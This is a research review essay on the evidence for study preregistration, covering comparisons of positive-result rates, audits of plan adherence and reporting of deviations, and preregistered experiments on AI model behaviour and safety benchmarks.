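None of these experiments asked anyone to preregister a study. *Evaluating the Pedagogical Effectiveness of Study Preregistration in the Undergraduate Dissertation* (Pownall, Pennington and colleagues, 2023) came closer by following 89 UK psychology students through their final-year projects. Fifty-two preregistered their dissertations, including a plan for analysing the data, and 37 did not. Before and after the project, the students rated eleven questionable practices, such as deciding to exclude data after looking at the results, on a scale from sensible to problematic.

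Preregistering had no detectable effect on these ratings or on the students' attitudes to statistics. But the students who preregistered became more confident that they understood terms such as p-hacking. Their average rose from 4.40 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, while the other students' average rose from 4.30 to 4.60.

The researchers did not assign students at random, and those who went on to preregister already reported more opportunity and motivation to do so at the start. The team had hoped for 200 students but ended up with far fewer because of failed attention checks and dropout, so the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. It also measured what students thought of questionable practices, not whether they used them. Of the 52 who preregistered, 27 said they had followed their analysis plan only "somewhat".

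Pownall and colleagues also preregistered their own study, as a registered report, but their article departs from one of its criteria. They planned to count a Bayes factor (a form of likelihood ratio) below 0.17 as evidence that preregistration had no effect. For the ratings of questionable practices it was 0.213, but they still describe it as support for no effect. The gap is small and the wording may be an oversight. Readers can detect the discrepancy only because the researchers wrote down the threshold beforehand.

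## Comparisons of preregistered and ordinary studies

Pownall and colleagues measured students' opinions of questionable practices. Working scientists' publications are better evidence of whether preregistration restrains them. P-hacking, HARKing and outcome switching all make failed predictions look like successes. If preregistration prevents these practices, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results (those that support the researchers' hypothesis).

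Researchers have compared preregistered and ordinary studies in medicine, psychology, economics, sports science and parapsychology. Most found fewer positive results among the preregistered studies, sometimes by a wide margin, but some careful comparisons found no difference. Scientists were not randomly assigned to preregister, so the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways from the start.

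### Heart trials before and after 2000

One of the widest gaps between registered and unregistered trials comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published in 2000 or later. All the later trials but none of the earlier ones had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

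Registration required investigators to declare a primary outcome, which made it harder to pick the most favorable measure afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators could have made one of those measures the primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

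This shows what the later investigators could have done, but it doesn't establish what the earlier ones did, and much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the decline. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo for comparison (64 percent, against 60 percent earlier). Unpublished failures are unlikely to matter much, since nearly all trials of this size get published. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the decline.

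Their tables show that easier outcomes in the earlier trials don't explain the drop. Those trials more often measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can usually shift more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among the trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes and heart attacks, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and only 1 of 21 afterwards.

The same tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of these investigators registered a trial that was already under way. Registering could still have committed them if nobody had seen the results yet, but less firmly than a plan made before the first patient enrolled.

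Other medical comparisons have had mixed results. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites one that found no difference between the outcomes of registered and unregistered trials. Another covered trials in Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a treatment, and found larger effects in the unregistered trials.

### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The ordinary papers came from a search for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis in each article, the only one examined, was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

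A success rate of 96 percent is too high to be a complete record of what psychologists tested. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a paper about sports science. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, meaning a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. Even if every hypothesis were true, one in five such studies should fail to detect the effect. If half the hypotheses were true, and 5 percent of the false ones came out positive by chance, the overall success rate would be about 43 percent. That is very close to the rate in the registered reports, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody knows what share of psychologists' hypotheses are true.

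Two other comparisons found smaller gaps. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) took their ordinary articles from a random selection of 90 psychology journals and found 79 percent positive results in them, against 64 percent in preregistered work. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.36 in the ordinary articles and 0.16 in the preregistered ones. Toth and colleagues (2021) drew their ordinary studies from the same papers or journal issues as the preregistered ones, and found 66 percent positive results in the ordinary studies and 48 percent in the preregistered ones. In their sample, 43 percent of the preregistered studies had an advance rule for when to stop collecting data, compared with 2 percent of the ordinary ones.

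Pick, Takola and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that both of these comparisons grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistrations. The comparisons therefore can't show what a registration achieves when no journal has reviewed the plan or promised to publish the result.

### A matched comparison without registered reports

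Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with ordinary studies. The preregistered studies had each earned a journal's badge for preregistration or a $1,000 prize from a campaign to promote it. The researchers paired each one with an ordinary study from the same year that cited many of the same works, so that the two would be on roughly the same topic. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences.

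| Measure | Preregistered | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size, as a correlation | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Errors in p-values that change the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Writing a plan may prompt researchers to do one, and many registration templates ask for it. Larger samples make a study more likely to detect a true effect and less likely to exaggerate it. But preregistered studies don't always have larger samples. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies that linked brain measurements to psychological traits, found almost the same median sample size in preregistered studies (95) as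 in the others (101). In that review, 81 percent of the preregistered studies reported at least one significant association, against 97 percent of the rest, though only 26 studies were preregistered.

Van den Akker and colleagues could have missed a moderate reduction, even though 69 and 68 percent are nearly equal. The 99 percent confidence interval for the preregistered studies, converted into percentages, runs from about 55 to 79 percent.

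They also had to count results differently in the two groups. For a preregistered study, they looked up the results for the hypotheses listed in its registration. An ordinary study has no such list, so they counted every result that wasn't exploratory or a routine check. This probably included minor results that nobody had predicted, which would help explain why their ordinary studies had a rate of 68 percent when Scheel and colleagues found 96. If so, the comparison understates the effect of preregistration. It may also understate the effect because a registered hypothesis that researchers silently dropped from their article did not count as a failure.

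Van den Akker and colleagues preregistered their own study and disclosed where they departed from the plan. They ended up with 193 preregistered studies instead of the planned 210, and they left predictions of no effect out of their comparison of positive results. They also reported that comparison as originally planned, which shows that leaving out those predictions made no difference.

### Economists who registered without a plan

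Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, looked for signs of p-hacking instead of counting supported hypotheses. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Eighty-three of the trials were preregistered. Economics is useful for comparing preregistration with and without a pre-analysis plan because its main registry doesn't require a plan, and only 44 of the 83 registrations included one.

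Their main tool was the caliper test, which compares the number of results that just reach statistical significance with the number that just miss it. By chance alone, the two numbers should be roughly equal. A surplus of results that just reach significance suggests that researchers pushed some results past the threshold, or that near misses went unpublished. Such results were about 2 percentage points less common in preregistered trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449).

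Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much journals favour significant results. A significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one in preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely in the other trials. They cite an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys that reached a similar conclusion in medicine, where p-values near the cut-offs looked much the same after journals began to require registration.

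Among preregistered trials, results that narrowly passed the 5 percent significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less common in those with a pre-analysis plan. A significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a nonsignificant one in trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in trials without one.

The evidence that preregistration works as long as the plan is detailed is weak. The analysis was exploratory and compared 44 articles with 39. The difference in narrow passes disappeared at the looser 10 percent threshold. Trials with a plan also did not do significantly better on narrow passes than trials without any preregistration.

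Part of the contrast therefore comes from the trials preregistered without a plan, which seem to have done worse than unregistered ones (2.09 against 1.67). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that future researchers examine whether some economists register as little as possible to look credible. Some of the registrations they read listed "health outcomes" or "female empowerment" without specifying how to measure them. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration.

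An AI company could likewise register only that it will test a model's hacking ability before release, and truthfully call the test preregistered.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The difference in support rates between registered reports and ordinary articles can depend on which hypotheses are counted. In *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared ten registered reports in sport and exercise science with 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. When they counted only the first hypothesis in each article, it was supported in 70 percent of registered reports and 86 percent of ordinary articles, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.095). When they counted every hypothesis, the rates were 54 and 79 percent, and the difference was highly significant. However, both comparisons include only ten registered reports,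 and a single report with many failed hypotheses could shift the second result.

In a larger test, O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), matched each of 170 registered reports, mostly in psychology and health, with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period. Matching by journal matters because journals that offer registered reports may also demand more of their other articles. Among articles that contained hypotheses, an average of 35 percent of the hypotheses were fully supported in registered reports, compared with 62 percent in ordinary articles. The people who judged whether each hypothesis was supported knew which kind of article they were reading, which may have influenced them in unclear cases.

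The gap that Scheel and colleagues found thus shrinks with closer matching and a fuller count, but a large part remains. The table lists the comparisons of hypotheses.

| Comparison | What the preregistered group contained | What counted | Preregistered | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | Registered reports | All hypotheses, full support | 35% | 62% |
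| Tsai and colleagues | Registered reports | All hypotheses | 54% | 79% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistrations | All hypotheses | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Any preregistered study | Whether the article's hypothesis was fully supported | 46% | 57% |

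Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. They call the difference of 11 percentage points between the two groups negligible because a standard measure of effect size was very low. But they had treated a difference of about 10 points as practically meaningful when calculating their sample size. The results contradicted the hypothesis outright in 28 percent of the preregistered articles and 15 percent of the others, with partial support making up most of the rest.

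The preregistrations varied a lot in what they fixed. In 69 percent of the preregistered sports articles that stated a hypothesis, the registration contained either a different hypothesis or none. A neuroscience audit described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* found that only 15 of 92 published studies had fully followed their plans. Because researchers often preregister badly, a small difference between preregistered and ordinary studies doesn't tell us what preregistration would achieve if researchers kept to their plans.

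Self-selection could push the results in either direction. Researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful and would have reported more failures anyway. They may also use registered reports for ideas they doubt, since the journal will publish the article even if the idea fails. Those ideas would fail more often in any format. Replications of doubtful findings might have the same effect, but by O'Mahony's account the figure for registered reports in Scheel and colleagues' sample stayed between 43 and 50 percent with or without replications.

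Changes over time are easier to account for. Van den Akker, O'Mahony and Tsai all compared articles from about the same period, so a general improvement in research habits should have affected both groups. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't do this because registration began for all of their trials at once.

### The plan, the review or the promise to publish

In a registered report, researchers write a plan, reviewers criticize it, and a journal promises to publish the result. Any of these steps could explain why registered reports have a lower rate of positive results than ordinary papers. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of attempts to reform statistics, points out that comparing the two kinds of paper doesn't identify which step is responsible.

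The promise to publish might explain part of the difference in success rates between registered reports and ordinary studies. Suppose ordinary psychology studies succeed 44 percent of the time, as registered reports do, and nobody p-hacks. For the published record to be 96 percent positive, about 97 percent of the failures would have to go unpublished. That seems too many for unpublished studies to explain the whole difference, and p-hacking and HARKing probably contributed. But even if only half of all failures went unpublished, the success rate in journals would rise from 44 to 61 percent.

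This could also help explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no difference. A psychologist who preregisters a study and gets a disappointing result can still decide not to write it up. If enough psychologists do this, the published preregistered studies will look as successful as the others, even if preregistration has stopped p-hacking entirely.

An AI developer usually decides whether to publish its safety test results. The equivalent of a journal's promise would be for the developer to commit, before the test, to publishing the result whatever it is. Without that commitment, a developer could run a well-designed test with a strict threshold and not report it if the model failed.

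Since 2012 the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a registry for experiments on alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review the plans for confirmatory studies and ask for changes to almost all of them, but no journal promises to publish the results. Researchers can't hide a plan once the administrators have accepted it. Wiseman and Watt found that 16 percent of 100 hypotheses on this registry were supported, compared with 47 percent of 204 hypotheses in unregistered studies from the same journals. They conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only if they involve serious scrutiny and openness.

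The conclusion may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review. Their preregistered figure includes results that researchers posted on the registry, whether or not a journal published them, while the ordinary studies all come from journals. Unpublished failures could therefore explain some of the gap. Watt also helped set up the registry.

One advantage of parapsychology as a test case is that only about 5 percent of the hypotheses should succeed if psychic abilities don't exist, as most scientists believe. The excess gives a rough idea of how much error remains, and 16 percent is still about three times too many. Wiseman and Watt note that preregistration doesn't fix problems such as poor randomization or participants picking up the answer through their ordinary senses.

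There is some evidence that registered reports are also better studies. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a project in which researchers rated the quality of registered reports and of ordinary articles from the same lead authors or the same journals at around the same time. This is a sensible way to limit self-selection, since it compares a careful scientist's registered report with the same scientist's other work. According to Pick and colleagues, the registered reports received higher ratings throughout. But scientists may still choose the format for their better-planned projects, and the Center for Open Science acknowledges that a randomized trial would give firmer evidence of causation.

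A journal could run such a trial by reviewing several hundred plans, randomly choosing which ones receive a promise of publication, and following all of them to see what their authors report. It could also randomly choose which plans reviewers see before the work begins, to measure separately how much the reviewers' corrections contribute.

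## Audits of how far researchers keep to their plans

If preregistered studies report almost as many positive results as ordinary ones, preregistration may do little, or researchers may not be following their plans. Several teams have checked whether researchers follow their registered plans by comparing the plans with the finished articles.

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. To get the badge, authors had to declare that a permanent public plan existed, and they could list any deviations from it. Nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. The 23 articles had 38 plans between them.

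The team excluded eleven of those plans before the comparison began. For four, the team couldn't tell which document was the final plan. One link led to a project page with several studies, where some files had the wrong study number. The other seven lacked basic details. Six didn't describe a statistical analysis, and three gave no planned sample size.

Two raters compared the hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion rules, procedure and analysis of the remaining 27 studies with their plans. Two studies had no deviations, and one disclosed all of its deviations. The other 24 (89 percent) had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose. Undisclosed deviations were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants or data (12 studies), where p-hacking is also easiest.

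Some of the deviations were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake and said so in the article. Nineteen of the 23 corresponding authors commented on the audit, and Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 ratings as a result. Some authors explained that they had deviated because a journal's reviewers asked them to. Others had left out details they considered standard practice, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address.

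The audit also favoured vague plans, because the raters recorded no deviation if a plan was loose enough to fit what the researchers eventually did. Claesen and colleagues did not measure whether the deviations changed any results, and they say their findings are not evidence of deliberate p-hacking. But a reader who saw the badge and didn't open the plan would usually have been wrong about what the researchers had fixed in advance.

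### Later audits in psychology

These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, so researchers might have improved with practice, but the evidence is mixed. Claesen and colleagues cite an audit of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020, in which adherence improved over time, though 65 percent still had undisclosed deviations. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues checked 300 psychology studies for *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), including the 193 in their matched comparison with ordinary studies, and found no improvement over time. Undisclosed deviations were frequent, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. Replications, which have an earlier study to copy, did no better than original studies.

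Van den Akker's dissertation, *Preregistration in psychology*, adds that plans were especially likely to lack detail on the statistical model and on how the researchers would draw conclusions from their results. A plan that doesn't state how conclusions will be drawn does not provide a falsification criterion, even if it describes the procedure in detail.

Other fields and types of study have similar problems. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* used the rating method from the *Psychological Science* audit and found that only four articles, 28 percent of the sample, had no deviations or disclosed them all. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found a median of eight undisclosed deviations per meta-analysis. Bennett and colleagues cite a check of 459 registered psychology studies, in which 52 percent left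 out a registered hypothesis and 57 percent added a new one.

In the neuroscience audit of 92 published studies, the articles matched on average only 60 percent of what the researchers had registered. Peter Clayson, who led the audit, told The Transmitter that busy researchers probably don't bother to report small changes they think won't affect the result. This is plausible, but it means that the people with the most to gain from a positive result decide which changes matter.

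### Plans in economics and political science

Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, studied 195 plans, mostly for field experiments, that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016. Using a test from the economist Benjamin Olken, they counted a main variable as clearly defined if two programmers could prepare the data from the plan alone and get the same answer. By this standard, 77 percent of the main outcomes were clear. A typical failure was to name an outcome such as "political participation" without saying how to measure it.

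The plans were much weaker on how to handle problems. Only 25 percent had a rule for missing data or participants who dropped out, and 8 percent had one for outliers (unusually high or low values).

Ninety percent of the plans stated clear hypotheses, but 21 percent listed 21 to 50 hypotheses and 8 percent listed more than 50. With 50 independent tests, the risk of at least one false positive is 92 percent. Only 29 percent of the plans with more than five hypotheses included a correction for the number of tests.

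Ninety-three of the plans had led to a public paper. In 61 percent of these cases, the authors reported results for all their main hypotheses. The median paper left out a quarter of the hypotheses in its plan, counting both main and secondary ones. Eighteen percent of the papers tested hypotheses that weren't in the plan, and 82 percent of those didn't mention this. In 14 cases, the statistical model differed from the registered one, and the authors acknowledged the change in only one of them.

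Ofosu and Posner still find the results encouraging, because just over half of the 195 plans had a clear hypothesis, clear main variables and a precise statistical model. They also argue that even an imperfect plan leaves less room for manipulation than no plan. In a separate survey of researchers likely to use such plans, about eight in ten said that drafting one led them to improve their study. Researchers can get that benefit even if nobody else reads the plan, but the survey result isn't evidence that the plans later restrained them.

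### Medical trials and the journals that publish them

Medicine has had registries for longer, and its rules are firmer. Hundreds of medical journals endorse guidelines called CONSORT, which require authors to report every outcome they planned to measure and to explain any changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading journals that endorsed these guidelines enforced them. They checked all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and sent a correction letter about every trial that broke the rules. They counted a change as correct reporting if a trial's authors had declared it.

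Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87 percent) needed a correction letter. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the 97 primary outcomes in the plans, but only 55 percent of the secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, that the authors had not declared as new.

Goldacre and colleagues did not check whether these changes made the treatments look better. They cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31 percent. Eight of those audits examined statistical significance and found that the switch favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, because they often couldn't see every outcome the investigators had measured. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all of the switching.

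The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* published 80 percent of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. One journal replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Both policies may be defensible, but they conflict with the guidelines that the journals had publicly endorsed.

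### When "preregistered" is only partly true

Researchers can call an article preregistered even if its main evidence has nothing to do with the plan. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes an article about pledges in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The article's abstract called the study "pre-registered", but the analyses didn't match the plan. The post treats this as a partial success for preregistration, because the public plan let outsiders see the problem.

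A more embarrassing case involved some of the best-known advocates of preregistration. In 2023, John Protzko, Brian Nosek and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They tested 16 new findings using preregistration and other rigorous practices, and reported that 86 percent of the effects held up when laboratories repeated the studies. Other researchers soon cited the article as evidence for preregistration. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, for example, used it to argue that preregistration and similar practices "can drastically increase the replication rate".

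Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then questioned whether the researchers had preregistered the project as a whole. The journal retracted the article in September 2024. In the notice, *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the editors wrote that the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they had said in the article that they had. The editors also wrote that the researchers had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data and had reported them incompletely. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but they disputed the editors' other concerns.

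The retraction means that this article isn't good evidence that rigorous practices improve replication, though they may still do so. The mistake is easy to make in a large project, because a team can register each experiment and still leave open how it will combine the results. An AI company could make the same mistake by setting a threshold for each of ten safety tests without deciding beforehand how many the model has to pass.

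### What makes plans tighter

More detailed forms seem to help. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared two formats on the Open Science Framework. One gave researchers almost no guidance. The other had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and staff checked that researchers had answered them all. The team scored 53 plans in the free format and 52 in the structured one on 29 choices that researchers could exploit, such as how to treat outliers. Scores ranged from 0, if the plan did not restrict the choice at all, to 3, if it settled the choice completely and ruled out any alternative.

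The median plan scored 0.57 out of 3 in the free format and 0.81 in the structured one. The difference is large by the usual statistical standards, but both scores are close to the bottom of the scale. The marking was strict, since a plan got a 3 for a choice only if it explicitly ruled out deviations. The scorers often couldn't tell how many hypotheses a plan contained, and two people reading the same plan agreed on the number only 14 percent of the time.

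The structured form helped most where it included a direct question. The criteria for drawing a conclusion, such as the significance level, were missing from 85 percent of free-format plans, compared with 2 percent of structured plans. But only about 10 percent of structured plans specified those criteria fully.

Bakker and colleagues did not assign the formats at random. Researchers used the structured form to compete for the $1,000 preregistration prizes and had to pass the completeness check to be eligible. The prize money, the check or the kind of person who enters such a competition could explain part of the difference between the formats.

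*Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* (2026), a registered report, tested an even more extensive form called PRP-QUANT. The 103 plans that used it left less room for manipulation than 52 plans that used the structured form from the Open Science Framework. Among the PRP-QUANT plans, the 29 that had gone through peer review left less room for manipulation than the 74 that had not. However, 14 of the 19 published articles that the team could compare with the corresponding plans contained undeclared deviations.

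A better preregistration form can therefore improve the plan without making researchers follow it or disclose changes. Deviations may even increase, because a more precise plan gives researchers more to depart from. An evaluator who wants a clean record has an incentive to write a vague plan, so anyone comparing how well AI developers keep their promises should first check how much each developer promised.

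### Eight ways a criterion fails

The table lists eight ways in which a criterion can fail, with an example and a possible remedy for each.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | A plan names "political participation" as its outcome but gives no measure | Have two people apply the criterion separately and see whether they agree |
| Missing decision rule | 85 percent of free-format plans gave no criteria for drawing a conclusion | State which results would count as a pass, a failure and inconclusive |
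| Silent deviation | Economists and political scientists changed their statistical model in 14 cases and mentioned it in one | Require a list of deviations in the report itself |
| Criterion changed near the result | The investigators in the paroxetine trial added new measures after a first look at the data | Keep every dated version and judge by the last one from before the data |
| Several registrations | Two studies in one psychology article had so many versions and partial updates that auditors couldn't identify the final plan | Mark one plan as final and link it to all the others |
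| Hidden pilot runs | 57 percent of free-format plans did not stop researchers from running several small studies and reporting one | Disclose every earlier run, or let an outsider hold the test material |
| A plan nobody checks | Only 18 percent of reviewers and editors of preregistered articles mentioned the plan | Make one reviewer responsible for comparing the plan with the report |
| No consequence | Two leading medical journals rejected every letter about misreported trials | Give somebody outside the team the power to require a correction |

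Auditors can usually detect the first three failures in the table by comparing the plan with the article. Hidden pilot runs and extra registrations are harder to find, because the evidence may be private. A researcher could register five versions of a study, keep all of them private and publish only the one that worked. When Ofosu and Posner asked researchers with private plans to share them, only 58 percent were willing.

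A change to a criterion can also be hard to see if the registry displays only the latest version. Goldacre and colleagues had to search the registry's archive for the last entry made before each trial began. Without that archive, investigators could change their outcomes just before publication and appear to have kept to their plan.

The table's figure for reviewers and editors comes from a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, which Bennett and colleagues cite. Only 10 percent of the reviewers and editors discussed how the plan related to the final article, probably in part because the comparison takes so long. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, even though they looked only at outcomes, and few unpaid reviewers will spend that long on a check they weren't asked to make.

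### When a deviation is justified

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that strict adherence to a plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis, and that departing from the plan can make their conclusions more valid. But a departure can also introduce choices that depend on the data, and these invalidate the statistics if the researchers don't account for them.

Lakens (2024), in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, gives five reasons for deviating. Examples make them easier to tell apart:

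- An unforeseen event, such as a power cut that ends data collection early.
- An error in the plan, such as copying the analysis for one experiment into the section for another.
- Missing information, as with Jolene's plan, which had no rule for babies who fall asleep.
- A violated assumption that nobody had tested, such as that two groups' scores are equally spread out.
- A false auxiliary hypothesis, for example that participants would understand the instructions.

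A result may no longer be convincing even if the researchers had a good reason to deviate from their plan. Lakens recommends asking how the deviation affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A deviation can improve one and reduce the other. In one study from the *Psychological Science* audit, the researchers excluded eight participants under a registered rule and then four more who had clearly not followed the instructions. Excluding the four probably made the conclusion more valid, since their answers were meaningless, but it made the test less severe because the researchers decided on it after seeing the data. They disclosed the extra exclusions and reported that the results did not change when they put the four back in.

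The most useful check is to run both the planned and the new analysis when possible. If the results disagree, the reader should be much less confident and can ask why the researchers preferred the new analysis. Sometimes the planned analysis is impossible or obviously wrong, and then the reader has to rely on the researchers' explanation or wait for a new study.

The timing of a change also matters. *Update your preregistration*, guidance for users of the psychology archive PsychArchives, advises researchers who haven't yet had access to their data to submit a new version, which gets a new timestamp while the old version stays on record. A change at this stage does little harm if the researchers really haven't seen any results. Once they have access to the data, the guidance recommends submitting a separate list of deviations with the article.

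Willroth and Atherton (2024) wrote *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations from preregistered plans, because they think researchers rarely follow a plan perfectly. They argue that preregistration is still valuable if researchers document their deviations well. They say most deviations in psychology go unreported or are not reported systematically.

Researchers can report deviations from their plans in a table. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a survey about AI in facial surgery, specifies one that lists the registered decision, the change, the reason and the result of the original analysis for each deviation. It would be sensible to add the date of the change and what data the researchers had seen by then, since readers need both to judge how much the data could have influenced the change.

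*Loss avoidance during social interactions* shows how short such a table can be. In one experiment, the researchers excluded a participant after realizing that this person had taken part in an earlier one. They also skipped some planned follow-up analyses because the main effects they were meant to explain had not appeared. The researchers explained both changes in a few sentences in the table and added the new exclusion rule to the plan for their next experiment.

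Teams that repeatedly run similar studies can avoid many deviations by writing down, once, default rules for situations that a particular plan doesn't cover. Political Science Now's *Standard Operating Procedures* describes a proposal for research groups to publish such defaults. Only 3 percent of the plans in Ofosu and Posner's sample relied on them. Defaults would suit AI evaluators particularly well because many of the problems evaluators face recur, such as crashed servers, runs that hit a time limit and models that refuse the task.

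## Preregistered experiments on AI systems

Vaccaro warns that specification search can become routine because experiments on AI agents are so easy to rerun. Standard benchmarks are also easy to rerun, but researchers running a behavioural experiment choose the questions and the scoring themselves, while a benchmark's are usually fixed by someone else.

Vaccaro showed how much this freedom can matter by testing anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. For example, people asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will probably then guess a greater length than people asked about 500. She created 2,430 versions of the same experiment by combining five estimation questions, nine language models, three kinds of instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of introducing the anchor and two rules for outliers.

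She scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and studies of people typically give 0.3 to 0.6. Scores ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. That researcher could even have reported "consistent" anchoring in three models from different companies, which would look like a check on the result even though those three results were selected from a much larger set.

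The demonstration shows how much room researchers have, but not how often they use it. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences in how strongly an anchor affects each model. A researcher who registers just one of the 2,430 versions still gets a somewhat arbitrary answer. Vaccaro's solution is to register a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results, then report every result.

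### Choices that create or reverse a finding

The preregistered study *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools or divide up a task. It covers 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. Two scaffolds changed the overall share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. A third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

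Even that drop may be due more to the test than to the models, because the third scaffold usually left the multiple-choice options out of the parts. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), 34 percent of the multiple-choice answers and 53 percent of the open-ended answers were not sycophantic. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models' behaviour.

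One of the benchmarks tests whether models refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keywords, instead of with an AI judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The registration had named an AI judge as the main scorer for this benchmark, which makes it harder to suspect that Gringras chose the scorer for its results. Registering a scorer doesn't make it accurate, though, and when another model rescored about 50 of these answers, its agreement with the study's labels was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

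The registration also mislabeled 500 questions as a test of sycophancy. Gringras later realized that they asked for facts, such as whether the model uses a particular component, so he added real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the original ones as a control. Gringras lists nine deviations and marks four as resolved. The others include an extra model, a different statistical method and an output limit that was too low because of a configuration error. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new questions, but it reused 600 from the main study and skipped the planned statistical tests. Gringras disclosed all of this, so readers can decide which results still count as tests of a prediction.

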